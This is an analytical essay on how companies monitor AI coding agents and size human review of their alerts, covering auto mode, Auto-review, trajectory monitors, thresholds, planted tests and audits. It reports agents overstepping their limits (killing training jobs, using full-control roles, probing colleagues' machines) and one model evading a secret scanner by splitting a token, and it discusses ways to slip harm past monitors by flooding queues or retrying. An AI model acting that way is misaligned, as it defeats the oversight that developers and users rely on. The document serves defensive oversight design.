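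Some of auto mode's blocks clearly mattered. In one session at Anthropic, it blocked an agent that tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another, a user asked for permission to view billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full control of the account. Three such incidents, all chosen by the company, can't show how often a block is right, but they show that an ordinary request can lead to a very harmful action without any attacker.

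### Seven denials in ten thousand actions

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It relies more heavily on a sandbox than auto mode does. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It needs permission for anything else, such as contacting an unfamiliar website, and a second Codex agent, rather than the user, decides whether to grant it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of OpenAI's own use.

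| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review, which approved them | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. Auto-review reduced the interruptions to three. The sandbox had already prevented most possible prompts without any assessment of what the user wanted, but its limits have to fit the work. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs, much as a hospital fits an alarm limit to a patient. It recommends this over teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same unnecessary requests.

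The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were right. If Auto-review catches 90% of harmful requests, at most about eight of the 720 were harmful, and possibly none were. Trębacz and colleagues also don't report what the users decided in the three cases that reached them. Those decisions would help show whether people look more carefully when a monitor interrupts them only three times in 10,000 actions.

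To check that Auto-review wouldn't get in users' way, Trębacz and colleagues compared its decisions with requests that users had approved. It approved 99.1% of them. This comparison treats the user's approval as correct, but the same article lists fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons users approve commands they don't understand. Some of the denials counted against Auto-review may therefore have been correct.

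Real traffic contained too few dangerous requests to measure recall, so OpenAI generated synthetic ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data after a prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a file or web page redirect the agent. When the researchers included deletions and data tampering, recall for prompt injection fell to 90.2%. They say Auto-review allowed the missed actions mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and they often agreed with that rating. Recall therefore depends partly on how serious an action must be to count as one the monitor should catch.

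On a third test, which used whole trajectories, Auto-review scored 96.1%. It got credit for a trajectory if it would have rejected any action in it. The score is a reasonable measure of whether the agent would have been blocked at some point, but it doesn't show that Auto-review would have stopped the action that did the damage.

Auto-review's 90.3% is hard to compare with the 83% of overeager actions that auto mode caught, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected 52 from real sessions. False alarms are just as hard to compare, because the rate depends on whether a company counts actions that the monitor never examined. Auto-review denied 1% of the requests it reviewed but 0.07% of all actions, and the second figure makes the same monitor look 14 times less intrusive.

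### When repeated blocks stop the agent

Auto-review stops the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews, during one turn of work. Auto mode has the same limit for consecutive blocks, but its other limit is twenty blocks in total over a session. A harmless agent that runs long enough can therefore reach that limit through false positives alone, after about 5,000 checked actions on average if the false positive rate is 0.4%. Auto-review's limit of ten in 50 is a rate of 20%, about twenty times the usual rate of denials, so a long turn doesn't by itself bring the agent closer to it.

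A monitor's mistakes tend to repeat, because an agent often retries the same harmless action in a slightly different form and the monitor may misjudge it again for the same reason. This makes three wrong blocks in a row more likely than if the mistakes were independent, in which case they would almost never happen. An interruption after three blocks in a row could therefore mean that the agent is persistently trying to do something harmful or that the monitor persistently misunderstands the task, and the user has to work out which.

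Users can also overrule Auto-review by picking a recent denial from a list and approving that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account, but can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This approval is much narrower than a rule allowing every Python command, since a user who clicks impatiently affects only one action.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. It never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent that hides its intentions may make requests that look harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for these risks.

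### Watching the whole trajectory

Auto mode and Auto-review decide on one action at a time, though they use earlier messages as context. An agent that works for days can take a series of acceptable steps towards a result that nobody would approve, as with the raw invoice data in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began to use a model designed to work for very long periods, it took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests hadn't covered, and OpenAI paused access to it.

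Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or an instruction from the user. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who examines what the model has done and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

Grouping actions this way gives the user one alert about a session instead of many about its steps. It also sends the alert to the person who knows what the task was. But the session waits until that person responds, so they have the same reason to decide quickly as a programmer facing an approval prompt.

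A false alarm also wastes more time when nobody is there to answer it. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. If a monitor had wrongly paused it at 11 p.m., the agent would have lost six of its seven hours. As agents work alone for longer, companies face more pressure to make their monitors pause them less often.

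The first version of OpenAI's new safeguards was deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". OpenAI doesn't give recall or false positive rates from before or after the change, so readers can't tell whether it improved the monitor's sensitivity or only raised the threshold.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small number of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out. In another case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to reach those of other employees without a good reason. A different judge might have rated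 these actions as more severe, so a count of the misses would be more useful than OpenAI's judgment that all of them were of low severity.

OpenAI also reports observing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice one. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested the company's internal monitoring as it stood on July 21 and found several gaps.

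### Who answers, and how fast

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed procedure for people who respond to alerts. It covers models OpenAI is still training and testing. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the rest of the trajectory. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

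If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Busy programmers tend to approve the prompts they see, so overload lets harmful actions through. Under OpenAI's rule, a team that runs out of time to review alerts should instead pause the model, even though this may stop harmless work. Researchers will quickly notice the interruptions and complain. Their complaints could push the teams to dismiss alerts too easily, but the company would at least find out that it had more alerts than it could handle.

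Paging three teams could create the problem that staff described in the Swedish emergency departments, where each person may think an alarm is somebody else's job. OpenAI doesn't say which team makes the final decision. The two half-hour periods also allow an hour to pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and an agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that time. Faster measures cover part of this gap. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The faster halt doesn't shorten the time people need to decide whether to give that order.

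OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that the company had in front of its human responders by October: detectors of internal activity, a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. Each layer spares people some false alarms but can also discard a real problem. If every layer passed on 95% of the real problems it received, and the layers' mistakes were independent, about 81% would reach a person. A company that reported only its first layer's recall would therefore overstate the share of real problems that reach its reviewers. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which can reveal missed problems if the audit includes activity that no layer flagged.

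None of these layers helps if the monitor doesn't cover the activity. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools. For its more capable models, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, but gives no estimate of the staff time involved.

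OpenAI's security team handles a different stream of alerts, from software that monitors employees' computers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that this software can show that Codex did something unusual but not why. An AI triage agent therefore reads the Codex logs, including the user's original request, Codex's actions and any earlier approvals. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behavior was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate.

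This should help with the benign triggers that take up much of security analysts' time, because the logs can show that the user asked for the suspicious action. But analysts may read only the triage agent's summary and repeat its mistakes. OpenAI could check for this by having analysts use the logs to judge a sample of alerts before they see the summary.

Before Nuro adopted auto mode, one of its engineers built a tool that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved about 90% of the actions and posted the rest to the messaging service Slack for a person to decide. At that rate, 100,000 actions would produce about 10,000 messages. The engineer abandoned the tool when auto mode came out, but still reviews by hand anything that Claude Code sends to other teams. Similarly, the platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a health technology company, set auto mode not to approve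 messages to other people. Both companies have kept human review for a few kinds of action based on what those actions affect, regardless of how the monitor rates them.

### What the companies leave out

Judging whether reviewers keep responding requires knowing how many alerts each one gets, how many of those are real, how quickly the reviewer acts and what the monitor misses. With these figures for several periods, a company could plot its reviewers' reliability against their workload, which is the curve r(N) that determines the best threshold. Researchers have collected at least some of these figures on hospital wards by filming nurses and checking alarms one by one. Companies could collect them more easily because their software already records every alert and click.

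Anthropic and OpenAI mostly report how their monitors perform on test cases and how rarely the monitors interrupt people. These figures are useful, but they don't show whether people make good decisions about the alerts they do receive. A company may want to keep its detection rules secret because an attacker could exploit them, but disclosing how many alerts a reviewer handles in a day would reveal much less. The table shows what six accounts of deployed monitors disclose.

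| Deployment | Alerts per reviewer | Share of alerts confirmed as real | Response time | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic (March and August 2026) | Not given; the system blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, and the agent can deal with a block without asking a person | Not given | Not given | 17% of 52 real overeager actions; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| Auto mode at Gusto (August 2026) | Not given; about 10% of session transcripts contain a block | Not given | Not given | Not given |
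| Auto-review, OpenAI (April 2026) | Not given; 3 in 10,000 actions reach a user | Not given | Not given | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories |
| Security alerts about Codex, OpenAI (May 2026) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Trajectory monitor, OpenAI (July 2026) | Not given | Not given | Not given | No count; OpenAI judged all misses in a small replay test to be of low severity |
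| Monitoring of training and testing, OpenAI (August 2026) | Not given | Not given | Targets only: 30 minutes to issue an alert and 30 more to clear it or pause the activity | Not given |

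## Setting thresholds, tiers and escalation routes for agents

A company rarely knows how queue length affects its reviewers' reliability, so it usually can't calculate the best alert threshold. It can instead measure how long a careful review takes, work out how many alerts its reviewers can judge properly in a day, and set the threshold to produce about that many. Nobody has tested this whole procedure in a trial, and the evidence for its steps is uneven. In the table, "moderate" means experiments on people support the step, though mostly in related tasks. "Weak" means the support comes from case reports, simulations or argument.

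| Step | Evidence | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Measure careful review time | Moderate | People judged approval prompts better when they had more evidence, and took longer |
| Fix a daily alert budget | Moderate for having a limit, none for any particular number | Anthropic's testers missed more after many prompts, but Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18 |
| Set thresholds to fit the budget | Sound arithmetic, weak evidence about people | Detection theory and Turan's simulation |
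| Assign tiers by harm and reversibility | Weak | One comparison of hospitals with and without tiered drug warnings |
| Name an owner and a backup | Weak | Interviews and accounts of single failures |
| Choose a safe default | Weak | Companies' own practice |
| Plant tests and audit below the threshold | Moderate for planted tests, weak for audits | Search experiments for the tests, sampling theory for the audits |

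### From review time to an alert budget

To measure review time, the company gives its reviewers a sample of past alerts and lets them read whatever they need. Reid and colleagues suggest also using these unhurried judgments as reference answers. If reviewers miss cases under their normal load that they catch when they have enough time, the difference shows how much harm goes undetected because of the load.

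The budget depends on the mean review time, which the median can understate. If 80% of alerts take five minutes to review and the rest take thirty, the median is five minutes but the mean is ten. A manager who planned with the median would expect twice as many reviews as reviewers can complete.

If each review takes ten minutes, a reviewer who spends six hours a day on alerts, with the rest of the day for breaks and other work, can do 36 careful reviews, and two reviewers can do 72. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper without a trial, recommends enforced breaks, shared shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The vigilance experiments support the breaks, but there is no comparable evidence for rotation.

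Some of the 72 places have to go to planted tests, audits and spare room for busy days, and the rest is the alert budget. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period, and they list warning signs to track, such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues give no figure for the maximum, so each company has to find its own.

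The company can then replay a month of logged actions, count the alerts per day at each threshold, and pick the lowest threshold that keeps alerts within the budget on nearly every day. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a false positive rate isn't an operating policy until someone converts it into a number of cases.

Accuracy doesn't show how much staff a system needs either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's for each to reach 76% reliability.

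A threshold that produces only as many alerts as reviewers can handle may still let too much harm through. The company then needs a better monitor, more reviewers or agents with fewer permissions. If it lowers the threshold without adding reviewers, the monitor will flag more harmful actions, but reviewers will miss them because the queue holds more alerts than they can check.

### Two reviewers and 200,000 actions a day

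Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and the company monitors them with a two-stage cascade like those already in use. Stage one flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Of the flagged actions, stage two keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 20 | 199,980 | 200,000 |
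| Flagged by stage one | 19 | 9,999 | 10,018 |
| Kept by stage two | 17.1 | 50 | 67.1 |

About one alert in four is real. With five planted tests a day, the two reviewers have 72 cases to judge, which is exactly their capacity.

The 0.5% is optimistic. The cascade as a whole wrongly flags one harmless action in 4,000, and Anthropic's monitor wrongly flags one in 250. At Anthropic's rate, the reviewers would get 800 false alerts a day. A company with a monitor like Anthropic's could stay within this budget only if its agents resolved most blocks themselves by trying something safer, as agents do in auto mode.

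The plan also has no slack. If alerts arrive independently, there will be more than 67 on nearly half of all days, and on about one day in four there would be more than 72 even without the planted tests. Capacity also halves when one reviewer is ill.

Leaving slack in the queue would mean missing only a few more harmful actions. Suppose stage two's scores form bell curves of equal width, as in the simplest version of detection theory. Raising its threshold until the average falls to 50 alerts a day would miss about one more harmful action every two days. That would free 22 places, enough for five planted tests, five audits and 12 spare. The queue would then overflow on about 4% of days, or more often if alerts come in bursts, as they do when an agent keeps retrying.

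### When the assumptions fail

The next table shows how the original plan, with its 67 places for alerts, performs when an assumption fails. Except in the last row, reviewers correctly judge every alert they read. If there are too many to read, they pick alerts at random, and actions whose alerts they don't read run anyway.

| Situation | Alerts per day | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 67 | 17 of 20 (86%) |
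| Volume doubles, same threshold | 134 | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| Volume doubles, higher threshold | 67 | 31 of 40 (79%) |
| Both stages are blind to a quarter of the harm | 63 | 13 of 20 (64%) |
| Both stages wrongly flag the same harmless actions | 1,017 | 1 of 20 (6%) |
| Reviewers recognize only half of the real problems | 67 | 9 of 20 (43%) |

When volume doubles, keeping the old threshold is the worst response, because reviewers then spend half their time on weaker alerts while actions that triggered stronger alerts run without review. The figure for the higher threshold again assumes that scores follow bell curves. Reading the 67 highest-scoring alerts would work about as well as raising the threshold. If actions with unread alerts stayed blocked instead, the system would stop 34 of the 40 harmful actions, but the backlog would grow by 67 cases a day, about 50 of them harmless.

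A blind spot shared by both stages is harder to notice. Suppose neither stage recognizes five of the 20 harmful actions, perhaps because they look as though the user approved them. The queue shrinks by only four alerts a day, less than its normal variation. Planted tests won't reveal the problem if the company bases them on kinds of harm it already knows. Reid and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge can make the same mistakes as the system it judges, so a monitor built on the same model as the agent is especially prone to this.

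The stages can also share false alarms. Stage one flags the harmless actions that look most dangerous, and stage two may flag the same ones. A company might test stage two on ordinary actions and find that it wrongly flags 0.5% of them. If all of those errors fell among the actions that stage one flags, reviewers would get 1,000 false alerts a day instead of the expected 50. The company can get a more accurate estimate by testing stage two only on actions that stage one has flagged.

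If reviewers recognize only half of the real problems, they let through 8.6 harmful actions a day, about three times as many as the two automated stages combined. With reviewers at that level, a monitor that missed nothing would stop only 1.5 more harmful actions a day. The company would gain far more by giving reviewers better evidence or clearer cases.

### Thresholds that follow the reviewer's workload

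Setting a fixed budget means assuming that a reviewer has the same capacity all day. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) drop that assumption for submarines, where the sailor who watches the cybersecurity display also tracks other vessels and plans the use of weapons. Their system would estimate the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 tracked contacts, three maneuvers within an hour or a torpedo in the water would each count as high load.

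The system would separately estimate how exposed the submarine is to a cyberattack, which depends mainly on whether it is communicating with the outside. High workload would raise the threshold for low-value alerts, and high exposure would lower it. The system would then handle each case automatically, have the sailor check the riskiest step, require a full review, or, if there is a connection, send the case to specialists on shore. It would also keep every case it hid from the sailor for a later audit, and occasionally have the sailor review cases it could have handled alone.

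A software company could do something similar for a reviewer dealing with an outage, but it should choose its workload signals carefully. If a long queue raises the threshold, an attacker can flood the queue with harmless actions and then slip a harmful one under the new threshold. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals that an attacker could influence, but their estimate of the sailor's capacity still includes alert volume. It would be safer to use workload to decide who receives an alert or how many agents may run, without changing the threshold for severe actions.

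None of these 2026 papers reports testing its proposal on people. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that the environment predicts how well people review, a hypothesis. Turan's load-aware threshold has been shown to work only with a simulated reviewer, and Reid and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues offer recommendations. Jarmak cites experimental support for a related idea. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, making them think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced their overreliance on it, although the advice didn't concern agents' actions.

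### Tiers, owners and safe defaults

An alert's tier should depend on how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could undo it, not on the monitor's score. The deadlines in the table are examples, since no experiment supports any specific deadline.

| Tier | Example | What happens to the work | Who answers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and irreversible | Deleting rows from a live database | The session pauses | Owner within 15 minutes, then the backup | The action stays blocked |
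| Severe or irreversible, but not both | Changing access rights on a shared server | The agent continues with other parts of the task | Owner the same day, then the backup | The monitor refuses the action and the agent looks for a safer way |
| Minor and reversible | Overwriting a scratch file | The action runs | Nobody, apart from audits | Nothing changes |

The check has to come before the agent takes an action that can't be undone. Jarmak notes that a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment can only document the result.

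Companies will want to move actions to lower tiers as they gain confidence. Jarmak recommends doing this for one class of action at a time, because hundreds of clean restarts of a service don't show whether an agent can safely replace passwords. A practitioner article that Jarmak cites suggests giving agents more freedom once people approve about 95% of their proposals unchanged. The article gives no measurements to support that figure, and an agent could reach it because people approve proposals without reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so by this standard agents would already qualify for more freedom in almost everything.

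Each alert needs one named owner and a backup. Jarmak argues that the owner must be able to reject the action, ask for evidence, narrow the task or let it resume, because otherwise they take the blame for something they can't control. The message should state what is at stake, ask a question the owner can answer in one line, list the options and explain why the system can't decide. Jarmak would also include a recommendation, but Mitchell and colleagues would have reviewers record their own view before seeing one, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already read. For severe actions, the company can do both by hiding the recommendation until the owner has answered.

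The user who gave the agent its task knows best what the request meant, but has a conflict of interest as owner because they want the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues advise against letting people approve work they benefit from. For the top tier, the company could ask the user what they meant and have somebody else decide.

The safe default for a severe action is to leave it blocked. When Claude Code runs without a user present, repeated blocks end the run. Such a default works only if the software enforces it. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make, and an audit later found scripts that let actions through when a required component was missing. A company can check for this by switching off its monitor in a test environment and seeing whether the agent stops.

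Approvals can also become outdated. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, the owner approves an hour later, and a colleague has saved new work there in the meantime. The approval should apply only to the folder as it was when the agent asked. If the folder has changed, the system should request approval again.

### Planted tests and audits below the threshold

Planted tests for reviewers work like the artificial threats that airports show to baggage screeners. The company inserts an alert about a harmful action that will never run, and records whether the reviewer stops it. The tests should cover several kinds of harm, because in the laboratory planting one kind of target did little to help people detect other kinds.

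At five tests a day, it takes weeks to get a useful measurement. If reviewers catch about half of the tests, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 30% to 70% after 25 tests, or one working week. After 100 tests, or four working weeks, it runs from 40% to 60%. The interval for each reviewer is wider because each sees only half of the tests.

In this example, the planted tests raise the share of real or planted problems in the queue from 25% to 31%, which probably isn't enough to change what reviewers expect to find. The tests could have more effect where harm is rarer. With two harmful actions a day instead of 20, five tests would raise the share from 3% to 12%.

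Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a rotation or retraining after a missed test. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse in performance reviews. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might refuse anything doubtful, which would improve their test scores but block a lot of harmless work.

Planted tests measure only what happens after an alert, so they can't settle the main objection to a higher threshold, which is that it makes the queue look better by hiding misses. A company would also see fewer alerts, a larger share of real ones and relaxed reviewers if its monitor had stopped detecting some kinds of harm.

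Random audits below the threshold can answer much of this objection. When the company in the example raises its threshold to cut the average from 67 alerts a day to 50, it stops flagging about 17 actions a day, and about one in 34 of these is harmful. If reviewers audit a random five of the 17 each day, they should find a harmful one about once a week. After a few months the company will have a fair estimate of how many harmful actions the higher threshold misses, and can lower it again if there are too many. Mixing the audited actions into the normal queue would keep reviewers from assuming that they are harmless.

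Harm far below the threshold is much harder to find. The original cascade misses 2.9 harmful actions a day among the almost 200,000 it doesn't flag, or one in 69,000. Five random audits a day would find one of these about every 38 years. If 600 random audits found nothing, they would show only that the rate is probably below 0.5%, which could still mean nearly 1,000 harmful actions a day. Random audits can still reveal whether the cascade is missing harm at a much higher rate than that.

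Auditors are more likely to find a miss if they review whole trajectories. If the 200,000 actions belong to 4,000 trajectories and each miss is in a different one, about one trajectory in 1,400 contains a miss, and five audits a day would take about nine months to find one. Each audit would take longer, though. A model from a different developer could first search a much larger random sample and pass what it finds to people, but it might miss some of the same things the monitor does.

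Jarmak recommends taking extra samples where the monitor is likely to fail, then weighting the results back to the normal mix of actions. Suppose the company audits five of the 17 actions just below the threshold and five of the other 199,933. Each harmful action found in the first sample represents about three that day, and each one found in the second represents about 40,000. If the company added the two counts without weighting them, its estimate of missed harmful actions would be meaningless.

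### How agents differ from patients

A command blocked by a gate has no effect while it awaits review, whereas a patient can get worse before a nurse responds to an alarm. Much of the ward research measured how fast nurses respond, but for a gate it matters more that the reviewer decides correctly. Speed matters again when a monitor checks actions after they have run, because the agent keeps working while the alert awaits review.

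Pausing an agent can cause harm, because it may be halfway through moving a database or repairing a service that customers need. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent can start other agents, which may keep running unseen after someone shuts down the first one. They recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every agent the first one started.

A false block may only make the agent retry, whereas every false alarm on a ward competes for a nurse's attention. This difference is the best reason to let agent monitors block more readily than hospital monitors sound alarms. But a retry also gives a harmful agent another chance. If the cascade in the example catches each attempt with a probability of 85.5%, and the attempts are independent, an agent that can try three times before the system stops it has a 38% chance of getting a harmful action through. The system should therefore stop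 an agent after fewer consecutive blocks when the actions are severe, perhaps after a single block.

Harmful actions by agents may also be rarer than emergencies on a ward. If two of the 200,000 actions were harmful, the same cascade would produce 1.7 true alerts and 50 false ones a day. Each reviewer would see less than one real problem a day, and nearly 97% of alerts would be false. That percentage is still within the range hospitals report for their alarms, but the kinds of harm that matter most would each be far rarer than two in 200,000 actions.

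Reviewers may disagree more about agents than clinicians do about alarms. The nurse scientists in San Francisco agreed on 95% of the heart alarms they both labeled, while Turan's three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about risk. A company should therefore have several people judge each planted test and use only those they agree on. Because these tests leave out contested cases, the scores will overstate how well reviewers handle them. A written policy may help more than practice with those cases.

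Unlike a patient's heart, an agent can learn to avoid its monitor. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner detected an access token, a kind of password for programs, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them when its program ran, and stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

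A threshold that worked last month may fail against a new model, even if the agents' tasks haven't changed, so companies should repeat their tests whenever they change the agent or the monitor. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep the monitor's scores out of the agent's training, because an agent rewarded for low scores may learn to hide harm instead of avoiding it.

Teams that monitor agents can easily adopt some hospital practices, such as removing alerts that never lead to action and assigning an owner to each remaining alert. Hospital figures for delays, limits and response times don't apply to agents, because those figures depend on how quickly a patient deteriorates.

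### Approving, judging or auditing

People disagree about the person's role in overseeing agents. Some think a person should approve every action, which is still close to common practice for short tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The best argument for this view is that users know what they meant, which a monitor can only infer. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They ran Claude Code on 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up branches or canceling jobs, varying how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.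 Auto mode failed to block 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, or 81%.

According to the published counts, about 51 of those 115 actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets edits inside the project folder run without a check. The classifier missed 70% of the actions that did reach it. The scenarios were built to be hard, so the 70% figure doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary work, but it shows that a monitor's recall can fall steeply when requests are vague. A classifier's recall figures also leave out any actions that bypass it.

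People don't carefully approve every action at scale. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If each reviewer did 36 careful reviews, the company in the example would need more than 5,500 reviewers. The stress test had no human comparison group, so we can't conclude from it that people would have done better. Human approval remains practical for actions that are rare and severe, and Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to live systems.

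A second view is that people should judge only the cases a monitor escalates, so their time goes where harm is most likely. Jarmak cites a 2025 experiment on agents that misbehaved covertly, in which escalating only flagged cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15% at a false positive rate of 1%. Jarmak also notes that this study is the review's only direct evidence for the practice, and that it didn't involve ordinary code review.

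Critics object that the monitor then decides what people see. Audits of cases below the threshold address this. Critics also say that reviewers who see only unusual cases forget what normal work looks like. Reid and colleagues would reserve some ordinary decisions for people to keep them in practice, which uses up part of the alert budget.

The third view is that models should decide and people should audit samples afterwards. The example strongly supports this where a wrongly blocked agent only has to retry. If every flagged action stayed blocked, the system would stop 17 harmful actions a day without any reviewers. Reviewers who can overrule the monitor can't raise that number, and if they recognize only half of the real problems, they lower it to nine. They only help by releasing 50 harmless actions, and the agent could have worked around most of those blocks. Their 72 reviews a day might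 do more good as audits, which don't delay anyone's work and so put less pressure on reviewers to approve.

Developers can also use the failures that testers find to improve a classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then gave its classifier more context about the code it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

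One objection is that an audit comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. Supporters can reply that a fixed rule or a sandbox should prevent such actions regardless of the monitor's output. These safeguards work for harms the company can list in advance, but not for a harmful sequence of individually permitted steps.

Mitchell and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that people who hand over their decisions gradually lose the skill to audit them. They reject the comparison with search engines, to which people adapted, because a search engine returns results to evaluate while an agent asks for permission to act. They argue that better explanations won't be enough, because explanations can be wrong and don't help a tired reviewer. They also don't expect better-aligned models to make oversight unnecessary, because models trained on the approvals of inattentive people may learn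 to produce whatever gets approved. Much of their evidence about lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it is uncertain how quickly auditors of agents would lose theirs.

No experiment has compared the three roles on the same actions, so a company has to choose between them based on the consequences of a mistake. A person should decide whether to approve actions that can't be undone, provided there are few enough to read. A person should also judge escalated cases where a wrong block would stop valuable work, such as an urgent repair. For the remaining actions, which are most of what an agent does, the monitor can decide and people can audit its decisions.
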